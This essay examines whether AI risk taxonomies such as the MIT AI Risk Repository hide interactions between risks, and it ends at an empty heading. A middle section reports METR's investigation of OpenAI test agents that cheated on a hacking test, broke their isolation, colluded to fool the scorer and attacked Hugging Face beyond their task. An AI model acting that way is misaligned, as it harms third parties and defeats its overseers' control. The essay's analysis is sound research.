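# Do AI risk taxonomies hide the interactions between risks?

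## How AI risks are sorted, and what an interaction between risks is

Criminals can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer networks, a chatbot can give a patient bad medical advice, and a few people or organizations can gain control over the technology. Companies, regulators and researchers who want to manage these risks usually start with a *risk taxonomy*, a scheme that sorts them into named categories. A *risk repository* is a database that gathers risks from many sources and labels them with one or more taxonomies.

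Once a taxonomy sorts AI risks into categories, people tend to manage each category separately, with its own scores, limits and person in charge. Critics object that this hides how one risk causes, worsens or offsets another. Defenders reply that taxonomies aren't built to model causes, and that without separate categories it would be hard to measure a risk or hold anyone accountable for it. Judging between these views requires some idea of how taxonomies sort risks, and a more exact idea of what it means for one risk to affect another.

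### What the categories are for

Much of the case for a taxonomy is that people use the same word for different risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, give the example of "privacy". In some frameworks it means that a model doesn't leak sensitive information from its training data, and in others it means freedom from government surveillance. Two officials could agree that privacy is their top concern and be worried about different things.

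Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers could use their scheme's categories as a checklist when reviewing a design. Auditors could plan tests around the scheme, and regulators could use its entries to specify what vague legal terms such as "harm" cover. Their paper does not document these uses in practice, though researchers have since built an expert survey on the same categories.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes taxonomies as a tool for the earliest stage of risk management, when an organisation is working out what could go wrong. When the organisation assigns responsibility, it uses a risk register, which lists each risk with its priority, owner and plan for reducing it. Developers' safety policies are often organised similarly. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three kinds of capability (biological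 and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and attaches safeguards to levels of risk within each.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest collection of this kind comes from Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions. As published in March 2026, it holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, nearly all dated after 2020. The researchers found 17,288 records through database searches, citations and expert advice. They used software to rank the records by likely relevance, which let them stop screening after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 that experts recommended between May 2024 and December 2025.

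Slattery, Saeri and colleagues sort AI risks with two taxonomies because their source documents classified risks in two different ways. An earlier version of their paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), gives examples. Some frameworks had broad categories for how risks arise, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others had narrower categories, such as "Misuse" or "Noisy Training Data". Neither set maps onto the other, so the team built a taxonomy for each.

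Both times, the team took an existing taxonomy, tried to fit the collected risks into it, changed the categories where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing.

The Causal Taxonomy asks three things about each risk:

- *Entity*: does a human or an AI system cause it?
- *Intent*: is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- *Timing*: does it arise before or after deployment?

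Each question also has an "other" answer for mixed or unclear cases, and every risk gets exactly one answer per question. By this count, the source documents attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The taxonomy records who or what sets off a risk, and when, but despite what its name may suggest, it has no field for another risk as the cause.

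The Domain Taxonomy sorts by the type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity: unfair treatment of some groups, and abusive content
2. Privacy and security: leaks of personal data, and attacks on AI systems themselves
3. Misinformation: false output, and the loss of a shared picture of reality
4. Malicious actors and misuse: propaganda, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons
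5. Human-computer interaction: leaning too heavily on AI, or handing it key decisions
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm: among others, inequality, power centralization, weak regulation and energy use
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations: among others, unreliable systems and systems that pursue goals of their own

The average source document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentions 20.

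Slattery and colleagues say that the domains overlap and that many risks span several of them, but their coding rule puts each risk only in the most relevant category. Suppose someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The coder can easily label the cause as human, intentional and after deployment. The domain is harder to choose, because AI-generated disinformation fits under both misinformation and malicious actors. Whichever one the coder picks, anyone who filters the database by the other will miss the entry.

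Two features of the coding affect how much a reader can conclude from a label. A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where needed, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks the same way. The reviewers also coded each risk as its source presented it, without inferring more. If a source described a cyberattack but not its possible consequences, the label left them out too. The repository has no data on likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, a gap its makers acknowledge.

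### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set in motion at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. It is a review of evidence rather than a database, so its categories are simply the sections of a chapter. Bengio and colleagues use three groups:

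- *Malicious use*, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The sections cover AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- *Malfunctions*, where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways. The sections cover reliability and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.
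- *Systemic risks*, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The sections cover labour markets and human autonomy.

The word "systemic" is an example of the vocabulary problem, since the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the source of the risk.

The 2026 edition has eight sections to MIT's 24 subdomains partly because its scope is narrower. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics covered in the 2025 edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. They describe the three groups as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Cross-references show some of the connections between risks that the headings cannot. For instance, the section on manipulation refers the reader to loss of control, because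 an AI system that can manipulate people might use that ability to evade oversight.

### Where cyber capability, biosecurity and power concentration sit

This report uses three risks as recurring examples. *Cyber capability* is the ability of AI systems to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Biosecurity* is protection against dangerous pathogens, including those that AI might help someone make. *Power concentration*, which the MIT taxonomy calls power centralization, means that a few people or organizations gain control over AI and the wealth or force it brings.

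| Risk | Slattery and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Domain 4, subdomain 4.2: cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Malicious use, section 2.1.3: cyberattacks |
| Biosecurity | Domain 4, subdomain 4.2, the same as cyberattacks | Malicious use, section 2.1.4: biological and chemical risks |
| Power concentration | Domain 6, subdomain 6.1: power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | No section in the contents list |

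The subdomain numbers here follow the 2026 paper. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists the cyberattack and weapons subdomain as 4.3, so the same number may refer to different subdomains in studies that cite them by number alone.

The two schemes group risks differently. The MIT scheme puts malware and engineered viruses in the same category, so a count of entries in that category doesn't show how many concern each. Bengio and colleagues treat the two separately and review quite different evidence for each. The cyber evidence comes from reported attacks and hacking competitions, while the biology evidence comes from laboratory knowledge tests and a few small studies of novices.

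Even within one scheme, a risk's category can depend on how a source words it. MIT's subdomain 7.2, on AI with dangerous capabilities, also covers weapons development and cyber-offence. A description of criminals using a model to write malware fits subdomain 4.2, while a description of a model becoming able to write malware fits 7.2, in another domain, although the capability may be a precondition of the crime.

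Power concentration is well established in the MIT repository. In the earlier version, Slattery and colleagues found it, grouped with the unfair distribution of benefits, in 41% of the documents, compared with 57% for cyberattacks and weapons. The safety report has no heading for power concentration but discusses it elsewhere. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, names it as one of the wider impacts under review. The labour-market section says that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital. A box in the cyberattacks section discusses tampering, which means interfering with a model's development so that it pursues hidden objectives. Bengio and colleagues write that some researchers fear this could give an individual or small group covert influence over highly capable systems, while others expect security measures to prevent it. A reader relying on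 the contents list would not know that the cyberattacks section describes a security failure leading to a concentration of power. The missing heading is weak evidence of what the writers think of the risk, because they had narrowed the report's scope so much.

### Five kinds of interaction

From here on, an *interaction* is any relation by which one risk changes the probability or severity of another. It helps to separate five kinds. The examples all draw on Bengio and colleagues.

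1. *Common cause*: a single condition raises several risks at once without any of them causing the others. Commercial pressure to release a model early can cut short its testing, which makes it likelier that both its usefulness to hackers and its usefulness to weapon makers go unnoticed.
2. *Enabling*: one risk makes another more probable. AI coding tools write software with bugs in it, and the bugs give attackers a way in.
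3. *Worsening*: one risk makes another more severe if it happens. An AI system that had escaped human control would be harder to contain if it could also mount cyberattacks against the people trying to stop it.
4. *Feedback*: each of two risks increases the other. People with mental health problems tend to use chatbots more heavily, and heavy use may in turn aggravate the problems.
5. *Offsetting*: a reduction in one risk raises another. If developers stop a model from answering questions about hacking, attackers lose some help, and so do the defenders who would have used the answers to find and patch weaknesses.

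The evidence for these examples is uneven. Bugs in AI-written code are well documented. The feedback case rests on early studies, and Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, so one of its two causal links may be weak or absent. The worsening case is hypothetical and concerns future systems.

Common cause fits the definition least well, because neither risk acts on the other. Instead, learning about one risk should change an observer's estimate of the other. If a newly released model turns out to be a great help to hackers, that suggests its testing was rushed, which makes it more likely that the model also helps with weapons. But blocking the hacking requests would not reduce the weapons risk. With enabling, by contrast, fixing the bugs also reduces the attacks that depended on them. The two relations can produce the same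 correlation in the data but call for different remedies, which is the main reason to distinguish them.

Worsening and enabling also need separate treatment, since a measure that makes an event rarer may not limit the damage when it happens. One risk can both enable and worsen another. For example, skill at cyberattacks might help an AI system escape its overseers and then stay free.

The kind of interaction a reader sees depends partly on the taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues list competitive dynamics as a risk (subdomain 6.4), defined as a race between developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Under their taxonomy, the rushed testing in the first example is one listed risk enabling two others. Bengio and colleagues instead discuss competition in their chapter on risk management, as an obstacle for policymakers. Competition is then a background condition,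 and the same example shows two risks with a common cause.

Finer categories will also produce more interactions between categories than coarser ones, even if the risks themselves are the same. For example, an effect of cyberattacks on biological risk would cross a category boundary in the safety report but stay inside MIT's subdomain 4.2. The offsetting example above stays inside the cyberattack category in both schemes, because the increase and the decrease are both in the risk of a successful attack.

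### Interactions between AI systems

The word "interaction" has other uses in this field. One of MIT's seven domains is human-computer interaction, which covers risks such as overreliance on chatbots. The "other" answer to the entity question includes risks that arise from humans and AI systems acting together. Both categories concern how people and machines deal with each other, not how one risk changes another.

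The word "interaction" is most likely to cause confusion in subdomain 7.6, multi-agent risks, where it refers to interactions between AI agents. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running software or sending messages, and a growing number of products use several agents together. Slattery and colleagues define the subdomain as risks from the incentives of interacting agents, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and from the structure of the systems they form, which can produce cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities. Only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed include it. Bengio and colleagues put the topic under reliability and describe a typical arrangement in which a lead agent divides a literature review among subordinate agents. An error by one agent can pass to the others, and agents built on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way.

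A failure that spreads from agent to agent is an interaction between systems, and a taxonomy can list it as a single risk. It becomes an interaction between risks only when it changes the probability or severity of another risk in the taxonomy, for instance when it weakens a company's security and a criminal breaks in.

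## The case that separate categories hide interactions

None of the critics below sets out the whole argument in one place, but their points fit together. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Categories guide what people measure, what they fund and whom they put in charge.
2. A record with a single category label has no room for a relation between two categories.
3. Some of these relations matter as much as the risks they connect, because they change the size of the danger or the choice of remedy.
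4. Nothing else in the process records the relations.
5. So people who manage AI risks by category will miss things that matter.

The claim about single labels is documented, since the people who built the databases describe the format themselves. The claim that categories guide decisions is only partly documented. Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use their taxonomies to decide where to put resources, and that companies show due diligence by documenting how they handle each relevant subdomain. They also suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI systems with technical standards. These are all proposals rather than documented uses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which attaches safeguards to separate kinds of capability, is a real example of categories guiding measurement and safeguards. The claim that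 funding also follows the categories is a guess.

The remaining two premises are inferences. One is that the relations between risks matter as much as the risks themselves, which rests on theory and particular cases. The other is that nothing else records these relations. That will vary between organisations, and it is the easiest part of the argument to attack.

Risk categories may partly result from existing divisions among specialists. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, describes several communities that approach AI with different concerns. National security officials may ask about military advantage, biosecurity and cybersecurity experts about barriers to misuse, and civil society groups about accountability or civil rights. If the divisions came first, removing the categories wouldn't make these specialists talk to each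 other.

### What the makers of the databases say

The MIT team already acknowledged in the 2024 version of its paper that its database leaves out "the interaction across different risks". In the same passage, Slattery and colleagues say that the database doesn't separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained system, from terminal ones, such as the harm that the system then causes. This also obscures how risks relate, because an instrumental risk matters for what it leads to, but the database lists the risk and the resulting harm as unconnected entries.

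In the 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues expect new kinds of risk to emerge where their domains meet. They give the example of a language model that controls a robot, which could create risks spanning system failures and human-computer interaction. They also write that existing taxonomies "rarely theorized these interaction effects", referring to interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour. The remark therefore isn't evidence that the field has ignored how one risk changes another.

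The absence of interactions from the repository may reflect how its sources were chosen. Slattery and colleagues collected documents that propose a classification covering several kinds of risk, and left out those about a single kind or about methods of risk assessment. These criteria would probably have excluded a study of how cyberattacks affect one other risk.

In its incident tracker, the MIT team also classifies about 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model assigns the labels. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* that each incident gets a single risk domain although many span several, but they don't say how many do.

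The Navigator is a website that brings the team's separate datasets together. A visitor chooses a subdomain and sees the risks researchers have described, the recorded incidents, and the relevant laws and policies. Michaels and colleagues call this "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave visitors to draw the connections. The site makes it much easier to compare different kinds of information about a single risk, such as cyberattacks. But to learn how cyberattacks affect another risk, the visitor has to open a second page and work it out.

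Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that, besides the labels, the tracker stores a short summary and a justification for each label. The original reports also remain available, so anyone who opens a record can read how one thing led to another. The problem arises when people count labels, as they do in charts and trend reports. The premise that nothing else records the relations is therefore doubtful for single incidents and more plausible for statistics.

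Such counts can be hard to interpret. On an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the socioeconomic and environmental domain, which includes power centralization, never had more than three reported incidents in a year. Power may centralize too gradually to produce an event that anyone would report. Or some incidents may have helped a group gain power but been classified elsewhere, for example under disinformation. With one label per incident, the count would be low in either case.

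### Hiding by splitting and by merging

A taxonomy can hide the interaction between two risks by putting them in different categories. Suppose a small group had exclusive use of AI cyberweapons. It might use them to coerce its rivals, then use the power it gained to keep the technology from everyone else. In the MIT scheme, the weapons belong under malicious actors and the group's power under socioeconomic harm, so no category covers how each reinforces the other.

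The definitions of power centralization and weapons risks make the connection between them even harder to see. Slattery and colleagues describe power centralization as leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, so an auditor who works from that definition will look for economic effects. Their definition of the weapons subdomain covers mass harm but not who might gain power from it. The scheme therefore has no place to record a loop between the two risks, however likely or unlikely that loop is.

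A taxonomy can also hide the relation between two risks by putting both in the same category. For example, stealing the design of a dangerous virus from a laboratory's network connects cyber capability to biosecurity, but cyberattacks and biological weapons share a subdomain. The theft would add one to that subdomain's count, just as ordinary malware would. Even a coder allowed to assign several labels would have no second label to assign. In the 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues list threat vectors, such as biology and cyber, among the variables that their categories do not capture.

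Redrawing the boundaries replaces one problem with the other. The 24 subdomains form 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). Splitting cyberattacks and biological weapons into separate subdomains would make 25 subdomains and 300 pairs. The relation between the two would no longer be hidden inside a category, but it would become one more relation that falls between categories.

The team has written some connections between risks into the definitions. The definition of competitive dynamics links them to unsafe releases, and the definition of AI systems that pursue their own goals states that such systems may seek power by using dangerous capabilities, which have their own subdomain. People who filter the spreadsheet by label will miss these connections unless they also read the definitions.

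### Why the relations might matter as much as the risks

The broadest argument that AI risks interact comes from complexity theory, the study of systems made up of many interacting parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies the theory to AI systems and to the society that uses them. It begins with the economist Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one whose overall behavior is hard to infer even from the properties of its parts and the laws of their interaction. If AI fits this description, even a complete and accurate list of risks would leave out much of what people need to know.

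Many AI products are built on a few foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to different uses. A defect in one of these models can reach every product that depends on it, so failures that look unrelated may share a source. Kolt and colleagues point to research in which models that wrote insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively. A taxonomy would put those behaviours in different categories, although they have a common cause.

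Interconnected systems can also feed back on themselves. Software that predicts house prices can influence what people pay, and those prices then shape its next predictions. Something similar can happen when developers train new models on the output of old ones. In an example from Kolt and colleagues, a legal model is biased against consumers, and training the next model on its biased documents could make that model worse.

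A small failure can also spread in a cascade. A power cut can bring down internet connections, and losing those connections can cause more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues imagine a faulty AI system at a wastewater plant releasing untreated waste, which harms people's health and marine life. They add that AI might one day run the water systems that cool the data centres AI depends on. Together, feedback and cascades make a system prone to tail risks, rare events with extreme consequences. An analyst who studied each component separately could easily underestimate these risks.

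Kolt and colleagues support the critics only indirectly, because they write about regulation and don't discuss risk taxonomies as such. The closest they come is to criticize the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. They object that this largely ignores how risks cascade. The objection is a little too strong, because the Act's full definition also refers to effects that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which they don't quote.

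Most of their examples of cascades come from outside AI or are hypothetical. They also say that AI systems in closed settings, with few connections to anything else, probably pose less severe risks. So the theory gives a reason to look for important relations between AI risks, but it doesn't show that any particular pair has one.

If small changes in a complex system can have very different results, a map of its interactions may not predict much either, which is a difficulty for critics of separate categories. Instead of such a map, Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators act early and at scale, revise rules as conditions change, and choose thresholds for intervention that allow for cascades.

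More specific links appear in a review of how people work with AI in fields such as medicine, journalism and defence. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, sort the problems into six clusters:

- misplaced trust, whether too much or too little
- mental burden
- unclear accountability
- loss of skill
- goals that conflict with human values
- anxiety and stress about AI

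Arrows then link the clusters. Checking a machine's output is tiring, and tired people take shortcuts, so mental burden leads to misplaced trust. Stressed workers may also hand more tasks to AI to cope, which makes them more dependent on it and weakens their skills.

In some of their examples, a remedy for one problem worsens another. Developers add explanations to an AI system's recommendations so that users can judge them better. But a busy doctor may find a long explanation exhausting and accept the recommendation with less thought. Designs that force users to think before they accept an answer can reduce overreliance, but they also add work and frustration. If one team were responsible for trust and another for workload, each could meet its own target by making the other's job harder.

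This is useful evidence for the critics, but it also counts against any claim that taxonomies *must* hide relations, because Ahmed and colleagues include relations in theirs. They lack data on those relations, and say that the strength and direction of the links remain "largely untested". Readers can mistake an arrow in a diagram for a finding when it is only a suggestion. The review also presents existing remedies as fragmented, in a table that assigns each problem to one cluster. But some of the same studies appear under several clusters, so the research may be less divided than it appears in the table.

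For security risks, the strongest statement is in a short article from the Federation of American Scientists, *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), which claims that AI changes the "speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". The article appeared in August, at the end of an 18-month project whose workshops drew more than 300 people. The claim is based on those discussions, and nobody measured the change.

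The Federation of American Scientists gives some of its reasoning in a longer report from May, which uses a national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. The report argues that AI may raise all three at once by making attackers more capable, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. Hypothetically, if each factor rose by 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), but a team that tracked only one factor would see a rise of 50%.

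But that calculation concerns the components of a single risk, so it doesn't show one risk changing another. The report's discussion of loss of control comes closer. Weak oversight is a vulnerability, but if it lets a powerful AI system escape control, the system itself becomes a threat. The formula has no term for a vulnerability that turns into a threat. The workshops also paired AI with only one field at a time (biosecurity, cyber, nuclear risk or military use), so they are better evidence of AI's effect on each field than of how the fields affect one another.

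### One break-in under three labels

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

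The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. By the estimate of the test's designers, about 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way, which the designers hadn't intended. METR reconstructs what followed:

1. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.
2. While looking, some noticed traces of other agents, from which OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.
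3. About 1,200 agents came to share a message board, where they organised joint projects to fool the program that scored the test.
4. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring program worked.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. A coder who had to file the incident under a single MIT subdomain could defend at least three choices.

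| Label | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | The break-in and its victim | No person set out to attack Hugging Face, and the agents mainly wanted to pass a test |
| AI pursuing its own goals | The agents knowingly went beyond their task | Hundreds of agents pooled their work, and many had tasks that nobody could complete |
| Multi-agent risks | The message board and the joint projects | Agents were already trying to cheat before they found one another |

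The cyberattack label would probably mislead people most. It belongs to the domain for malicious actors. In the 2024 version of the repository, Slattery and colleagues found that sources attributed 76% of the risks in this subdomain to humans and described 85% as intentional. An analyst counting such incidents could reasonably mistake this one for another case of criminals using AI and recommend stricter checks on customers. Those checks would not have helped here, because the agents were part of OpenAI's own test.

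The other two labels suggest better remedies, but incomplete ones. The natural response to misaligned goals is to change how developers train the agents, and the natural response to multi-agent risks is to isolate the agents properly. Neither label would lead anyone to repair the impossible tasks, which came first in the sequence.

METR's account includes two of the five kinds of interaction. The search for cheats enabled the coordination by leading agents to discover one another. The coordination then worsened the result. METR judges that the group reached milestones a single agent probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR also cautions that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

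The order of events is fairly certain. The main message board started on July 8, and the attack began on July 11. What would have prevented the attack is less certain. Repairing the tasks might have been enough, or the agents might have found another reason to cheat. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. It also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and some of those agents made mistakes that the investigators took a while to notice.

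METR recovered this whole story without a new scheme for recording interactions, which is a fair point in defense of taxonomies. But its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Few of the 1,600 incidents in the tracker will get that kind of attention, so analysts will depend much more on labels and short summaries for the rest.

### Whether several labels would be enough

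One way to fix this is to let coders use more than one label. In the pilot study described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models had to pick one category in each taxonomy, but the team suggests that future models could instead score how relevant every category is. The break-in at Hugging Face would then turn up in searches for both cyberattacks and AI system failures, which would be an improvement.

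Misaligned goals and multi-agent risks both belong to the domain for AI system failures, so they would share one score if the model scored only the seven domains. Each would get its own score if the model scored all 24 subdomains.

Even then, the scores wouldn't show which risk acted on which. If criminals broke into a company and tampered with its AI agents so that the agents worked together against their owner, the same three labels would apply, perhaps with the same scores. But the cyberattack would come first and cause the misbehaviour, whereas at Hugging Face it came last. Better network security would stop the criminals at the start, but at Hugging Face it could have blocked only the final step, and the agents would still have been cheating and coordinating.

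The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of labels. For any two risks A and B, A may influence B, B may influence A, both may be true, or neither. Three labels make three pairs, so the same three labels are compatible with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns of influence, not counting any common cause outside the three.

Relevance scores also don't measure how strongly risks interact. A high score means that a category describes the incident well, and two categories can both do so even if neither risk had much effect on the other. The tracker's harm ratings already have this limitation. Mylius describes separate severity scores for ten types of harm, including financial loss and privacy infringement. An incident can score highly on both, but the scores don't show whether the loss of privacy led to the loss of money.

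Counting labels across many incidents would help somewhat. If two labels appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, researchers have a reason to look for a connection. But the count is the same whichever risk came first, and a common cause can produce the same pattern. The database also contains only reported cases, which may not resemble AI use in general. And the counts omit any relation that hasn't yet produced an incident, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI-assisted pandemics or seizures of power.

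To close these gaps, a record would need to state which risk affected which, how strongly, and on what evidence. Those are difficult judgements. In the MIT pilot, two experts independently rated the severity of harm in ten incidents, and their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreeing on how much one risk had contributed to another would probably be at least as hard.

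## The case for keeping risks in separate categories

People who defend separate categories can accept that risks interact and still argue that listing risks is a different job from modelling them, and that a good list makes the modelling easier. As with the critics, nobody sets out the whole argument in one place. Most of it comes from people who build taxonomies or audit AI systems, and they were explaining their own work rather than answering objections.

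### Listing risks and modelling them

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into stages. An organisation first sets the scope and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and severe the consequences are, judges whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if it isn't. In this scheme, a repository helps with identification, and interactions between risks are examined later, during analysis. Peter Slattery, the first author of the MIT repository paper, is also a co-author of this one.

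*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines risk modelling as building detailed scenarios and estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. A scenario might cross several categories, running from a stolen password to a power cut to deaths in a hospital. So listing risks in separate categories needn't limit the models built from the list.

In VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, published when the repository launched, Slattery called it a foundation for "more specific work" and said the team would next ask experts which risks concerned them most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now maintains several datasets, each for a different question, because no single one captures the whole subject, according to its *About Us* page. The repository lists what risks exist, the expert survey assesses which matter most, and the incident tracker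 records harm AI has already caused. Other datasets cover laws and remedies. These resources do divide the work, but none is meant to determine how one risk changes another.

The Navigator doesn't do this either. Michaels and colleagues chose "co-location rather than synthesis" partly because the datasets were developed independently and have different flaws. For instance, their collection of laws and policies is skewed towards American sources. If a subdomain has many laws and few incidents, the laws may be working, coders may have filed the incidents under another domain, or the laws may be American and the harm elsewhere. A ready-made conclusion on the website would therefore often be wrong.

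That is a good reason to be careful about comparing laws with incidents, but it doesn't explain why each page should cover only one risk. Michaels and colleagues justify joining the datasets by saying that some patterns are invisible in any one dataset alone. Critics say much the same about looking at each risk alone. The planned improvements include more datasets and a mapping from risks to remedies, but no links between risks.

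Slattery and colleagues offer a more general defence. They say the frameworks they collected were built with different "lenses", which "reveal and obscure different aspects of the AI risk landscape". They add that their own starting taxonomy was also a lens and may not match the original papers' view of the risks. If every scheme hides something, it may be sensible to use several, as the MIT team did. But this helps with interactions only if one of the schemes includes them, and neither MIT taxonomy does.

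The inventory defence also depends on somebody carrying out the later stages. Ziosi and colleagues write that the use of established risk analysis methods for frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also point out that planning choices determine which impacts an organisation emphasises, whom it consults and what tools it uses. If a company plans its analysis around a list of separate risks, it may never commission a model that connects them.

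### Coverage first

A map of interactions can include only the risks its makers have thought of. In 2024, the broadest framework the MIT team had found covered just 70% of the risks in the team's database, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. Slattery worried that decision-makers who relied on incomplete overviews would develop "collective blind spots". In the 2025 version of the paper, Slattery and colleagues found that no document covered all 24 subdomains. The broadest covered 19, compared with 20 in the 2026 version, and the average was 8 in both.

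Gaps like these weaken a study of interactions even more than they weaken a list of risks. A document that mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains covers a third of them but contains only 28 of the 276 possible pairs, or about a tenth. Even the broadest document, with 20 subdomains, contains only 190 pairs, or 69%.

A missing category can leave part of an incident unlabelled. The MIT taxonomy launched with 23 subdomains and later added one for multi-agent risks. Without it, a coder labelling the break-in at Hugging Face would have had no category for the way hundreds of agents worked together.

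The averages make existing frameworks look somewhat worse than they are, because some cover only language models and deliberately leave out other risks. Even so, coverage is a strong argument for listing risks before studying how they interact, though a weaker one for postponing that study now that a broad list exists.

### What tests and legal duties need

An auditor can't test "privacy and security" in general. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains that Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. This produces 70 active subcategories, and a typical audit uses about 10 to 30 of them.

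Their main example is a model that leaks personal data. The test puts email addresses in the model's input text and counts how often the model reveals them. They used published results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed none of the addresses when nobody encouraged it to. It revealed them in 51% of trials after seeing one example of the model disclosing such information, and in 84% after three. The worst result determines the grade, so the model received an E, the lowest available. Averaging the three results would have given 45% and hidden how quickly the rate rose as examples were added.

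Eticas needed two severity scales even for the narrow risk of a model revealing personal data. If a user supplied the data, Eticas applies its highest severity rating once the model reveals 60% of it. If the data comes from the model's training, the threshold is 30%, because the user may not know about the exposure. A single threshold for a broader category would not have distinguished these two failures.

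The example also suggests that separate categories can help people study interactions. The MIT taxonomy puts leaks of personal data in subdomain 2.1 and attacks on AI systems in 2.2. Planting examples of disclosure is a simple way to attack a model. Because the testers had defined what counted as a leak, they could measure how much the attack increased leaks.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues are less satisfied with the MIT repository, which they call "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". They say it doesn't show an auditor how to get from the name of a risk to a test, has too many entries for planning an audit, and lists equivalent risks from different sources separately. They attribute these problems to the repository's comprehensiveness and don't consider them flaws in a review of this kind. Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its test methods private, as the paper discloses,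 so it has a commercial interest in the gap it describes.

This complaint concerns measurement, so critics of separate categories can't just add it to their case, but one part of it does bear on interactions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that the repository lists "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and a lack of diversity among developers as entries of the same kind. These could be three steps in one sequence, in which a team that lacks diversity overlooks a biased dataset and the resulting system discriminates. Eticas deals with this by listing, under each risk, the mechanisms through which it can appear.

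That solution works within a single risk but doesn't cover relations between risks. Eticas grades a whole category by starting from its worst subcategory and then adjusting for how widespread the concerns are. Two serious problems would affect the grade in the same way whether or not they made each other worse.

Legal duties also need boundaries, because a company has to know what the law requires and a regulator has to be able to show a breach. The EU's AI Act calls for codes of practice that set out a taxonomy of the systemic risks from general-purpose models. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no EU instrument requires an equivalent taxonomy for systems that combine several agents. In such systems, risks can cascade from one agent to another, several providers share responsibility, and the system as a whole can misbehave even when every component complies with the rules.

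This is the problem the critics raise, applied to law, but the proposed remedy is another taxonomy. *AI Agents Under EU Law* also discusses a scheme that groups risks by how the parts of a system interact. So a legal duty must apply to something clearly defined, but that can be an interaction. The argument supports having categories, but not any particular set of them.

### Agreeing on words

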